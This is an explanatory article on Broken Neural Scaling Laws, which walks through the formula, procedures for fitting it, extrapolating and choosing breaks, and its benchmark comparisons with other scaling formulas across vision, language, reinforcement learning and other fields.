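# Empirical tests of Broken Neural Scaling Laws across vision, language and reinforcement learning

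## How to test whether a scaling formula predicts larger models

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its scale, meaning the number of training examples, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the amount of computation. Researchers plot measured performance against one of these quantities to get a scaling curve, fit a formula to the curve, and then extrapolate, using the formula to predict performance at scales nobody has trained at yet. Extrapolation matters because the largest training runs are expensive, and the methods that perform best in small experiments often don't perform best in large ones.

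The simplest candidate is a power law, in which error shrinks by the same factor each time scale grows tenfold. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but many real curves bend. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022; presented at ICLR 2023) proposes a formula for such curves, the broken neural scaling law (BNSL). The formula, already common in astrophysics, joins several power laws with smooth transitions called breaks. The paper's main claim is that BNSL, when fitted to the small-scale part of a curve, predicts the large-scale part more accurately than earlier formulas do.

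Testing whether a scaling formula predicts larger models requires splitting the curve into smaller and larger scales, fitting the formula to the smaller ones, choosing how many breaks to allow, and measuring the forecast's error on the larger ones.

### The BNSL equation

Let x be the quantity that grows and y the performance measure, for instance an error rate. Then

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

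where the product runs over the breaks i = 1 to n. With no breaks the product disappears and y = a + b·x^(−c₀), an ordinary power law plus a constant.

The constant a is the error that remains as x grows without bound. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets the slope of its first segment on logarithmic axes. If the curve starts flat because small networks do no better than guessing, c₀ is zero and b is the guessing-level error minus a. Each break adds three constants. The first, dᵢ, is the break's location on the x-axis. The second, cᵢ, is the change in slope. A positive cᵢ makes the error fall faster, and a negative one slows the fall or turns it into a rise. The third, fᵢ, sets how sharp the break is, with a small value giving a corner and a large one a long, gentle bend. A BNSL with n breaks therefore has 3 + 3n free constants, or six for one break and nine for two.

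A small example shows how a break can affect a forecast. With one break and a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0, c₁ = 0.5, d₁ = 100 and f₁ = 0.5, the equation reduces to y = (1 + (x/100)²)^(−0.25). The error y is then 0.998 at x = 10, 0.841 at 100, 0.315 at 1,000 and 0.100 at 10,000. Suppose a researcher measures only the first two values and fits a plain power law to them. Error falls by about 16 percent over that tenfold increase in x, and the power law repeats that percentage fall for each further tenfold increase, so it predicts about 0.71 at x = 1,000 and 0.60 at x = 10,000. The last prediction is about six times the true value, a log error (the natural logarithm of that ratio) of about 1.8, even though the power law fits both measured points exactly. Fitting BNSL to those two points would not have helped, since they cannot determine its six constants.

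### The four earlier formulas

The comparison formulas come from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022). The paper sorted the formulas then in use into three families, added a new fourth, and released a benchmark of scaling curves for comparing them. Caballero and colleagues used the same labels and curves. In the table, k is a negative exponent, y∞ is the lowest error that scale can reach, and y₀ is the error of random guessing.

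| Formula | Equation | Constants to fit | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = β·x^k | 2 | A straight line on logarithmic axes |
| M2 | y = y∞ + β·x^k | 3 | A floor |
| M3 | y = β·(1/x + γ)^(−k) | 3 | A shift γ that bends the line |
| M4 | (y − y∞)/(y₀ − y)^α = β·x^k | 4, with y₀ fixed | A flat start near guessing level |
| BNSL | see above | 3 + 3n | Any number of breaks |

M1 uses one power law for every scale. M2 also accounts for irreducible error, such as that caused by wrong labels, and is identical to BNSL without breaks. Caballero and colleagues trace M2 to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues on test error and training-set size.

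There are two versions of M3. The one in the table comes from work on machine translation, and its shift matters at large x, where 1/x is close to zero and the curve levels off. In their review of earlier work, Caballero and colleagues write M3 as y = a(x + d)^b + c, where the shift matters at small x, before the network does better than guessing. The two versions give different curves and have different numbers of constants, so anyone who repeats the comparison should state which one they fitted.

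The argument for M4 rests on an experiment in which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on artificial data. They flipped 20 percent of the labels at random, so the best achievable error was known to be exactly 0.2. The error curve went through three stages: a plateau near guessing, fast improvement that did not yet follow a power law, and finally a power law. M2 recovered the true curve only after the researchers discarded every point before the final stage, while M4 recovered it no matter how many early points they discarded. Setting α to zero turns M4 back into M2, so a researcher gives up little by using M4 on a curve that is already in its final stage. None of the four formulas can describe a curve that falls and then rises again, as some real curves do.

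### Splitting the curve

The test begins by setting aside the largest-scale measurements and using them only to score the fit. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give an example in which holding out these points changes the answer, even though a simple formula already fits the curve well.

"Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision" tested M2, a power law that falls towards a fixed error floor, on ViT/B/16, an image-recognition network with 110 million parameters. The network was pretrained on subsets of JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images. Its error was then measured on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, after it was shown ten labelled examples of each class. This is a downstream measurement because the task differs from the one used in pretraining; an upstream measurement uses the pretraining objective itself. When M2 was fitted to the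 results up to 500 million images seen, exponents from about −0.24 to −0.40 gave almost identical curves, because a steep fall towards a high floor looks much like a gentle fall towards a low one. The data in that range therefore could not settle which exponent was right. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 best predicted the error measured between one and two billion images. With an exponent of −0.24, a tenfold increase in data removes about 42 percent of the error above the floor; with −0.40, it removes about 60 percent.

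Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cut each benchmark curve at half its maximum scale, fitted the formulas to the points below the cut and scored them on the points above it. The predictions therefore reach no further than twice the largest fitted scale. For the machine-translation curves, they fitted the formulas to points at up to 256 million sentence pairs and made a single prediction, at 512 million.

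Extrapolating by a factor of two is a lenient test, because a formula can miss a break completely and still look tolerable. In the worked example above, the power law through x = 10 and x = 100 predicts 0.80 at x = 200, where the true value is 0.67. The log error is about 0.18, a tenth of what it becomes at x = 10,000. A tester who cares about runs ten times larger can use the same procedure but place the cut at a tenth of the maximum, provided enough points remain below it.

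### Fitting the constants

Fitting BNSL is harder than fitting a straight line, because many combinations of constants fit better than similar combinations without being the best overall, and an optimiser that starts near one of them can get stuck there. Caballero and colleagues therefore fit it in two stages. They first run a grid search over a coarse set of values for all the constants and keep the combination with the lowest mean squared log error. They then use nonlinear least squares to adjust the constants from that starting point until the error stops falling. Both routines come from the Python library SciPy.

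For numerical stability, the fitting procedure adds 1 to every actual and predicted value before taking logarithms. This gives less weight to the low end of an error curve, which is usually the large-scale end and the part nearest to the prediction. When a forecast is ten percent too high, the logarithms of the actual and predicted values differ by about 0.033 after the addition if the true error is 0.5, but by only 0.001 if it is 0.010. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), which presents a successor formula for several quantities that vary at once, adds 10^(−16) instead of 1, so its fitting criterion practically matches the score. It also replaces the grid search with 20 random starting points and keeps the one that fits the training points best.

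Researchers who apply the 2022 recipe to noisy data may have to alter it further. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, a study with Rish among its authors, fitted a one-break BNSL to the loss of language models during training, with the number of training steps as x. They wanted to measure what they call loss deceleration, an abrupt slowdown in improvement early in training. The original method proved unstable on these curves, and they made several changes:

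- They fixed a at zero, which left five constants.
- They fitted the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the step number, and thinned the points so that they lay evenly on the logarithmic axis. Without the thinning, half of the points in a run of 262,144 steps would fall within the last doubling.
- They estimated starting values from the slopes on either side of a guessed break, by default at step 6,000, and dropped the grid search.
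- They smoothed the loss with a moving average whose window lengthens as training proceeds. At step t it covers the steps from t/1.2 to t.

With these changes, the uncertainty on the fitted constants was typically about 1 percent. Mircea and colleagues were describing training runs they had already observed, so this figure shows that the fit is stable but doesn't measure forecast accuracy. Fixing a at zero is also riskier in a forecast than in a description. A curve that keeps falling with a = 0 approaches zero loss, which no language model can reach because text is never fully predictable. It is better to keep a in the formula when extrapolating far.

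### Choosing the number of breaks

The optimiser cannot choose n, the number of breaks, because n is a whole number and an extra break never worsens the best achievable fit, so picking the closest fit would always favour more breaks. Caballero and colleagues suggest using a validation set. The tester sets aside the few largest fitting points, fits BNSL with different numbers of breaks to the smaller points, and keeps the number that best predicts the validation points. The true held-out points stay untouched throughout. Caballero has since directed readers on an online forum to this procedure as the way to get the best extrapolation. The 2026 successor adds a step that the original recipe does not spell out. After choosing the number of breaks, the tester returns the validation points to the data for the final fit, because they are the fitting points closest to the scales being predicted.

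The tester can use the same method to decide whether to crop the curve. If an early, sharp break lies well below the largest fitting points, the measurements before it may add nothing to the forecast, and the tester can drop them and fit a simpler formula to the rest. In the worked example, a two-constant power law through the points at x = 1,000 and x = 10,000 predicts 0.0317 at x = 100,000, where the true value is 0.0316. But Caballero and colleagues also show curves with only one fitting point beyond the last break. Forecasts for these curves need the earlier measurements, because a slope cannot be determined from one point.

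Fitting a one-break BNSL takes at least six points, one for each of its constants. Two validation points and one held-out point bring the total to nine, with no spare points for the fit, and each point requires a training run or a checkpoint. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample may be too small for a good fit, and that organisations with more computing power can make better forecasts. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found BNSL particularly slow to fit because choosing n, the number of breaks, requires repeated fits.

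Formulas can also be compared without a validation set. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compared a plain power law, a power law with a floor and two smoothly broken power laws by AICc, a criterion that favors a close fit, penalizes each extra constant and corrects for small samples. A broken power law scored best for dataset size, and a power law with a floor scored best for parameter count. AICc allows every point to be used in the fit, which helps when points are scarce. However, it evaluates a formula only on the range already observed, which is a weakness when the goal is to predict larger models.

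### Scoring the prediction

The usual score is the root mean squared log error, or RMSLE:

RMSLE = √( (1/N) · Σ (log yᵢ − log ŷᵢ)² )

Here yᵢ is the measured value at a held-out point, ŷᵢ the predicted value and N the number of held-out points. Suppose two held-out error rates are 0.20 and 0.10 and the formula predicted 0.22 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of the measured and predicted values differ by 0.095 and 0.105. The squares of these differences average 0.0101, and the square root of that average, the RMSLE, is 0.10. When RMSLE is small, it roughly equals the typical relative error, so this forecast was off by about 10 percent. That approximation fails for larger values. The power law in the worked example scores about 1.4 on its two missed points, which means a typical error of a factor of e^1.4, or about four.

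Taking logarithms keeps the large errors at the start of a curve from outweighing the small ones at its end. Predicting 1.0 when the true value is 0.99 counts as a miss of about 1 percent, and so does predicting 0.1 when the true value is 0.099.

Caballero and colleagues print a margin, the root standard log error, beside each RMSLE. They calculate it from the spread of the squared log errors across one curve's held-out points. It therefore reflects how much the size of the formula's error varies between those points, but not how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained with new random seeds. On the translation curves, the printed margin is zero because there is only one held-out point, which does not mean the prediction is certain.

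A single fitted curve also doesn't show how uncertain its forecast may be. Lee and colleagues give the example of a curve that is flat over the whole fitted range. It may have reached its floor, or it may not have started to fall yet. Both explanations fit the data but lead to opposite forecasts, and the fitting procedure returns only one.

To compare formulas over many curves, researchers often report a win rate, the share of tasks on which a formula has the lowest extrapolation error. A narrow win counts as much as a win by a factor of ten, so researchers should also report the RMSLE values.

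### The overfitting objection

The obvious objection to BNSL is that it can fit anything. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough segments, such a formula fits any smooth curve in one variable. The 2026 successor proves the slightly stronger result that, with enough breaks, a BNSL can approximate any continuous positive curve arbitrarily closely over a bounded range. The proof uses the same argument that establishes this property for neural networks. On logarithmic axes, each break adds a smoothed ramp, so a BNSL without the constant a is a small neural network with one unit per break.

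In the comments on the online interview *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, one reader called the formula "overparameterized without causal justification". Another objected that the formula gives no way to tell when the next break will come.

Broken Neural Scaling Laws answers the charge of overfitting by arguing that extrapolation is the real test. A formula that only fits noise should predict held-out points badly, and BNSL has the lowest error on most tasks in the shared benchmark. The paper adds that a whole curve often needs only a few breaks, and most of its plots show the region around a single one. This is a good answer as long as the held-out points don't influence any decision, including the number of breaks, n, and the crop point. A tester who tries one break, then two, then a crop, and keeps whichever comes closest to the held-out points has fitted the formula to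 those points. The paper offers the validation set as "one way to go about" choosing n, which is advice to the reader rather than a record of how n was chosen for each curve. Anyone who repeats the test should write down the rule for these choices before looking at the held-out points.

The complaint about the next break is stronger. Caballero replied in the same thread that whether a break can be seen coming depends on how sharp it is. He said a gentle break gives some advance sign, although seeing it takes a very large number of seeds, and a sharp one gives none. In the worked example with f₁ = 0.5, the curve has already dropped a quarter of a percent below its starting level at x = 10, a tenth of the x value at the break, and a researcher could detect that drop by averaging enough runs. With f₁ = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the drop is about five parts in a trillion.

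## Scores on the shared vision and language benchmark

The broadest comparison of BNSL with alternatives uses 92 scaling curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues collected, 72 for image classification and 20 for language. In each curve, the amount of training data increases while the network size stays fixed. Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to the half of each curve with less training data, then compared its error on the other half with the errors of M1 to M4. BNSL had the lowest error on 69.44 percent of the vision tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks.

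### The tasks

The vision curves come from six networks in three families. BiT/50/1 (61 million parameters) and BiT/101/3 (494 million) are residual networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT/S/16 (32 million) and ViT/B/16 (110 million) are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. MiX/B/16 (73 million) and MiX/L/16 (226 million) are MLP-Mixers, which also work on patches but replace attention with fully connected layers.

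Alabdulmohsin and colleagues pretrained all six networks on JFT-300M and tested them on four smaller datasets: Birds 200, CIFAR-100, Caltech101 and ImageNet. Before each test, the network received 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples (shots) of every class. Six networks, four datasets and three shot settings make 72 tasks.

The x-axis shows the number of images a network has seen in pretraining, including repeats, up to the point where its downstream accuracy peaks. A network that trains too long on a small subset, such as 12 million images, overfits and its downstream error rises, but the cut-off excludes that rise. The benchmark therefore hardly tests BNSL's ability to describe a curve that turns upward, an ability that M1 to M4 lack.

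Ten of the language curves come from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests for language models. One network with 262 million parameters was tested, with one or two worked examples, on five of its tasks: linguistic mappings, questions about Wikidata facts, unit conversion, data wrangling and date understanding. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues picked the five tasks on which pretraining helps most. This excludes tasks whose curves stay flat for a long time, which are among the hardest to forecast.

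The other ten language curves are upstream measurements. Five show the loss of language models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters. The remaining five show the loss of translation networks that divide their layers differently between an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation.

### Where BNSL wins and loses

M4 is second in vision, with the lowest error on 13.89 percent of tasks. In language, M1 and M3 share second place with 10 percent each. M4 has 0 percent in language even though it ties with M2 for the lowest error on the smallest language model, because the percentages credit each task to a single formula.

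Caballero and colleagues give win rates only for vision and language as a whole. The table below is a new tally of their individual scores, excluding one Caltech101 task on which BNSL ties with M3. The last column gives the median across tasks of M4's error divided by BNSL's, so a value above 1 favours BNSL.

| Group | Tasks | Lowest error: BNSL | Median M4 error ÷ BNSL error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds 200 | 18 | 16 | 1.7 |
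| ImageNet | 18 | 15 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | 11 | 1.05 |
| Caltech101 | 18 | 8 | 1.3 |
| BIG-Bench | 10 | 7 | 1.1 |
| Language modelling | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Translation | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |

BNSL's lead in vision comes mostly from Birds 200 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it wins 11 tasks, but its typical margin over M4 is only about 5 percent, and on Caltech101 it wins fewer than half. BNSL also does better with some networks than others, winning 11 of the 12 tasks for BiT/101/3 but only 6 of the 12 for MiX/L/16.

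The 72 vision tasks are also related to one another. Twelve of them come from each network with the same pretraining, and a network's 10-shot and 25-shot curves on the same dataset are likely to have similar shapes. Fifty wins out of 72 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the curves were unrelated.

A formula's win rate also depends on which other formulas it is compared with. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared only M1 through M4, M4 was best on more than 70 percent of the vision tasks. Adding BNSL cut that figure to 14 percent, although M4's forecasts were no worse. In a direct comparison, which avoids this problem, BNSL has a lower error than M4 on 55 of the 72 vision tasks and 17 of the 20 language tasks.

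### How large the gains are

One of BNSL's clear wins is on the 10-shot ImageNet curve of BiT/101/3, where its RMSLE is 0.0067, compared with 0.0306 for M4 and 0.127 for M1 and M2. If the true error rate were 0.300, BNSL's forecast would typically be off by 0.002, M4's by 0.009 and M1's and M2's by 0.04. BNSL's error is much smaller than M4's in relative terms, but both forecasts would be accurate enough for many purposes.

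BNSL clearly loses to M1, M2 and M3 on the 25-shot Caltech101 curve of MiX/B/16. It scores 0.193, a typical error of about 20 percent, while the other three all score 0.083. M2 is BNSL with no breaks, so with zero breaks, BNSL should have scored close to 0.083. Caballero and colleagues reported the worse forecast, which suggests that they didn't use the held-out points to choose the number of breaks on this task.

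A workshop abstract for the BNSL paper described the improvement as an order of magnitude. The later abstract says "considerably more accurate", which fits the scores better. On the median vision task, M4's error is about 1.5 times BNSL's. The largest gain over the best rival on any vision task is a factor of 8.8, on the 5-shot Caltech101 curve of BiT/101/3. Only one of the 92 tasks, the translation network with six encoder and six decoder layers, shows a tenfold gain over the best rival. BNSL scores 0.0014 there and M4 scores 0.0205, but that result is based on a single held-out point.

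Tenfold gains are common only against weaker formulas. On ImageNet, for instance, BNSL's error is less than a tenth of M1's on 14 of the 18 tasks. Switching from a plain power law to BNSL could therefore reduce error a great deal on such curves, but anyone already using M4 should expect a smaller improvement.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Caballero and colleagues obtained the scores for the rival formulas, M1 to M4, by correspondence with Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead of refitting the formulas themselves. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had fitted them with a different optimiser, which alternates between solving for some constants exactly by least squares and adjusting the rest by gradient descent. Gradient descent moves in small steps towards a lower error, and the step size, or learning rate, was 10^(−7). BNSL's fit began with a grid search, so its advantage could come partly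 from better-fitted constants.

On 57 of the 72 vision tasks, M1 and M2 have identical errors to all three printed digits, so M2's fitted floor on those tasks must have been zero or very close to it. That may be correct, because a curve that is still steepening on logarithmic axes shows no sign of a floor. Alternatively, gradient descent may have barely moved the floor from its starting value. Fitting all five formulas with one optimiser would settle the question, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues released most of the curves needed.

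A second problem concerns M4's language scores, which differ between the two papers. On three tasks the difference changes the winner:

| Task | BNSL | M4 in the BNSL paper | M4 in its original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 28 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 0.0169 | 0.0181 | 0.013 |
| Unit conversion, 2-shot | 0.0070 | 0.0076 | 0.0029 |
| Linguistic mappings, 2-shot | 0.0095 | 0.0106 | 0.0092 |

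With M4's original scores, BNSL would have the lowest error on 12 of the 20 language tasks, or 60 percent instead of 75. The two are nearly tied on linguistic mappings, but on unit conversion M4's original error is less than half of BNSL's.

The discrepancies do not all favour M4. For the language model with 262 million parameters, M4's error is 0.0018 in the original table and 0.0009 in the BNSL paper. The original table also repeats the M2, M3 and M4 values of the translation network with six encoder and six decoder layers in the row for the decoder-only network, while the BNSL paper has different values in those two rows. The tables alone do not show why the scores differ, so anyone who cites the 75 percent figure should also mention the 60 percent one.

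### Later tests by other groups

Three later papers compare BNSL with newer methods, and each sets it a different problem.

Lee and colleagues also extended single curves, but used a transformer instead of a formula. They trained it on artificial scaling curves, built from pieces of M3 and M4 with up to three breaks, and on curves that fall, rise and fall again. The transformer receives the first part of a curve and returns a range of possible continuations, so the number of breaks doesn't have to be chosen separately. They report better point forecasts than those from existing formulas, along with estimates of uncertainty.

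Lee and colleagues' training rules also limit what the transformer can learn to predict. When an artificial curve only falls, the part to be predicted never contains a new break, because they considered unexpected future breaks too hard to predict from a falling curve. Their method therefore shares BNSL's main weakness, although it can estimate how uncertain a forecast is.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, forecast how a language model's accuracy on 66 downstream tasks changes during training. They trained a neural network on 144 earlier training runs to predict accuracy over the last 80 percent of a new run from the first 20 percent. They used BNSL differently, to convert average validation loss into accuracy, fitting a separate curve for each task to the earlier runs.

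In this setup, BNSL received the new run's true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but it didn't use the accuracies already observed in that run. Averaged over the ten published rows for a standard group of tasks, the mean absolute error was 3.5 percentage points for BNSL, 3.6 for a simple S-shaped (logistic) curve and 1.8 for the neural network. BNSL was the most accurate method on one row, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. A version of the neural network given past accuracies but no losses had an average error of 2.1 points, which suggests that a run's own early accuracies are more useful than its future loss.

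BNSL's error was about four times higher on unfamiliar model families than on new seeds of familiar models. The unfamiliar families were Pythia, a series of transformers with up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid, which mixes attention with recurrent layers. The result is a reason not to fit BNSL to one family of models and apply it to another, but it provides little evidence about how well BNSL extends a model's own curve, which is what the shared benchmark measures.

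*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reports the least favourable results for BNSL. It proposes a formula with separate inputs for model size, the number of unique training examples and the total number of examples seen, and compares it with BNSL and other formulas on nine collections of training runs. Four collections were Bryant and Liu's own, covering handwritten digits, small photographs, a fluid-flow equation and children's stories. The other five were previously published and contain language-model runs. Model size and data vary together in all nine.

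Bryant and Liu ran two kinds of test. In random cross-validation, they predicted each fifth of the runs from the rest. Most of the predicted runs had both smaller and larger neighbours in the fit, so this test is close to interpolation. To test extrapolation, they held out either the roughly 10 percent of runs with the most compute or the runs with the most data. The table shows the errors, measured as RMSLE, for one published collection, 245 language-model runs from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. The Chinchilla formula adds one power law in model size and one in data to a constant floor.

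| Formula | Error on the fitted runs | Random cross-validation | Most compute held out | Most data held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNSL, two breaks | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| M4, data as input | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Chinchilla formula | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Bryant and Liu's formula | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

BNSL's extrapolation error on the runs with the most compute is about eight times that of the new formula. But its error is 0.064 even on the runs used to fit it, so most of its error on this collection doesn't come from extrapolation.

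The trouble comes from having only one input. Suppose two models train on the same number of tokens (pieces of text), and the larger one reaches a loss of 2.0 while the smaller one reaches 2.4. A formula whose only input is the amount of data must predict the same loss for both. The best single prediction is 2.19, which leaves a log error of 0.09 on each. Extra breaks can't help because they only change how the predicted loss varies with the amount of data, which is the same for both models. Using compute as the input causes the same problem, since the same amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot.

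Bryant and Liu describe BNSL's input as a composite of size, data and compute but don't say how they combined the three. On most of the nine collections, BNSL scores nearly the same as M4 with data as its input, so the extra flexibility of the breaks helped very little. In both extrapolation tests, the new formula beat BNSL on every collection in at least 95 percent of 200 resampled fits.

The fitting procedure may have put BNSL at a further disadvantage. Bryant and Liu started the search for break locations at random values between 10 and 1 million, but the smallest training set in the published language-model collections has about 5 million tokens. If x was the number of tokens, every search started with all its breaks below the smallest data point. At least one fit also failed outright. In one set of results, BNSL has an error of 37.3 on the highest-compute runs of a published collection,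 so its forecast was off by a factor of about 10^16. The median error over 200 refits for the same test is 0.122.

These results are consistent with BNSL's wins on the shared benchmark, where each curve describes one network and only the amount of data increases. But they show that BNSL is unsuitable for choosing how to divide a budget between model size and data, a limitation that the 2026 successor formula addresses.

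## Reinforcement learning and other fields tested on single published curves

The shared benchmark covers only image classification and language. To test BNSL more widely, Caballero and colleagues took measurements from the figures and tables of other papers and plotted BNSL's forecasts against the held-out points. They describe these forecasts as accurate, but they report error scores and forecasts from competing formulas for only two curves, both from vision transformers. Readers have to judge the other fits by eye.

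A plot of this kind shows that BNSL can fit a curve of that shape, but not whether a simpler formula would fit it equally well.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, such as points in a video game. Agents usually have no test loss like a language model's, so researchers measure the mean return, which is the average reward per game, or the Elo rating, which they calculate from wins and losses against other players. Both rise as the agent improves. BNSL can describe a rising curve if the constant b is negative, in which case a is a ceiling instead of a floor.

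| Game and algorithm | Quantity increased | Metric | Training runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, AlphaZero | Training compute | Elo | 6 |
| Connect Four, AlphaZero | Training data (game positions) | Elo | 6 |
| Connect Four, AlphaZero | Parameters | Elo | 6 |
| StarPilot, PPG | Training compute | Mean return | 3 |
| Heist, PPO | Training levels | Mean return | 4 |
| Hex, AlphaZero | Search during play | Elo | 1 |

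Caballero and colleagues colour the fitted and held-out points differently in their plots, but they don't state how many there are of each.

The Connect Four data come from *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022). The paper studies AlphaZero, which learns a board game by playing against itself, with a neural network guiding its search through possible moves. Neumann and Gros varied the width of the network from 4 to 256 neurons per layer and calculated ratings for 1,326 Connect Four agents. For the compute curve, Caballero and colleagues used only the Pareto frontier, which consists of the best agents at each level of compute.

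Neumann and Gros had already described these curves with a simpler formula. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until the agents played almost perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 220 points, enough for the stronger agent to score 78 percent against the weaker one. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 350 points. The straight line has two constants, compared with six for a one-break BNSL, and its ceiling can be determined using a program that plays Connect Four perfectly. Caballero and colleagues didn't compare the two formulas on these curves.

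The Hex test varies the amount of search during play and leaves training unchanged. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and then let each network search between 1 and 512 positions (nodes) per move. Elo followed an S-shaped curve, so M4 would have been a natural comparison, but Caballero and colleagues fitted only BNSL. They used one network with two layers of 128 neurons and plotted its curve once against the number of nodes and once against compute. Compute here is the number of nodes multiplied by about 4.12 million operations, so the compute plot adds no evidence.

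Elo ratings are also a poor match for the log errors used in fitting and scoring BNSL. Adding the same number to every rating changes the log error but leaves all predicted game results unchanged. If the true rating is 1,100 and the forecast is 1,000, the log error is 0.095. Adding 1,000 points to both reduces it to 0.049. Jones set perfect play to zero, which makes the ratings of weaker players negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Anyone fitting BNSL to these ratings must first shift them or reverse their sign, and Caballero and colleagues don't say which they did. It would be better to report the error in rating points, because a 100-point gap always means the stronger player should score about 64 percent of the available points.

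StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter in which the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained networks with 1/64 to 8 times the standard number of parameters, using a variant of the Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) algorithm. They saw no reason for the mean return to rise smoothly with compute. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach a return of 5 or 10, but little more to reach 15 or 20. A break in the curve of mean return against compute may therefore reflect how the game awards points, and a different scoring rule could move it.

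Hilton and colleagues mention broken power laws as one way to handle such curves, but propose replacing the return with "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any network in the family reaches that return. The frontier then becomes a straight line by definition, and the method can estimate the best network size for a given budget. Predicting the return at a larger budget still requires a formula like BNSL.

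The StarPilot frontier also consists of snapshots taken during training runs, so neighbouring points can come from the same run and share its random errors. This makes a smooth continuation into the held-out range more likely than if each point came from a separate run.

In Heist, the agent searches a maze for coloured keys, opens the matching locks and steals a gem. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, to train agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The x-axis is the number of levels in the set. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so those with larger sets saw more varied levels in the same amount of training. The return ranges only from about 2, for an agent that cannot see the screen, to a maximum of 10. Near the top of that range, even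 a crude forecast has a small log error, such as 0.105 for predicting 10 when the true return is 9.

In more recent work, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made longer forecasts using the games StarPilot and Craftax. Their scaling laws predicted performance, the best allocation of resources and the best training settings for runs with up to 100 times more compute. They used a version of Elo adapted to single-player games as an alternative to mean return. By scaling up training according to their laws, they also set a new record on Craftax.

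### Seven other fields

Caballero and colleagues took their speech data from a 2022 paper by Radford and colleagues on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. The video data come from Henighan and colleagues (2020), and the image data come from Nichol and Dhariwal's 2021 study of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Xie and Yuille (2020) supplied the data on adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to images altered to fool it. Shridhar and colleagues (2021) supplied the data on robot control. The last two rows of the table use results from Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained language models on human feedback.

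| Field | Data from | Quantity increased | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Radford and colleagues | Parameters | Performance on FLEURS, a multilingual speech test |
| Video generation | Henighan and colleagues | Training compute | Test loss |
| Image diffusion | Nichol and Dhariwal | Training compute | FID, a distance between generated and real images |
| Adversarial robustness | Xie and Yuille | Compute to process one image | Error rate on altered images |
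| Robot control | Shridhar and colleagues | Training demonstrations | Task success with seen or unseen colours |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Bai and colleagues | Parameters | AUROC |
| Human feedback | Bai and colleagues | Parameters | Elo from human preferences |

Caballero and colleagues state how far the forecast extends only for out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike the training data. The held-out model is more than ten times larger than the largest model used to fit the curve. The metric, AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a random unusual input above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Errors near the top of this scale look deceptively small. A forecast of 0.98 when the true value is 0.99 is off by about 1 percent, but it doubles the distance from a perfect score.

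The video curve shows upstream loss, and Henighan and colleagues had already described curves of this type with M2. A useful test would show whether adding a break improves on M2's forecast, but the plot includes only BNSL.

The robustness result is narrow because, as Caballero explained in an online comment, the networks were both trained and tested on altered images. An automated attack altered each image to make the network fail, using 30 rounds in training and 20 in testing. The curve therefore provides no evidence about ordinary networks or other kinds of attack. Caballero and colleagues also combined error rates from a table with compute values read off a figure, which can introduce errors.

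In the robot tests, an arm learns by imitating demonstrations, and the tests with unseen colours use colours missing from those demonstrations. Each success score is an average over 100 trials. At a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a forecast error of 5 points may be due to sampling noise alone.

### How to judge a single-curve test

One of the plots shows how well CoLT5, a language model built for long inputs, answers questions about stories as its context length (the amount of text it can take in at once) increases. The curve has only four points, at 8,192, 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 tokens. With at least one held out, at most three remain for fitting, which is too few to determine the constants of even a one-break BNSL. A good forecast here therefore depends on where the optimiser happened to start and stop. If only the last point was held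 out, the forecast also reaches just twice the largest fitted length.

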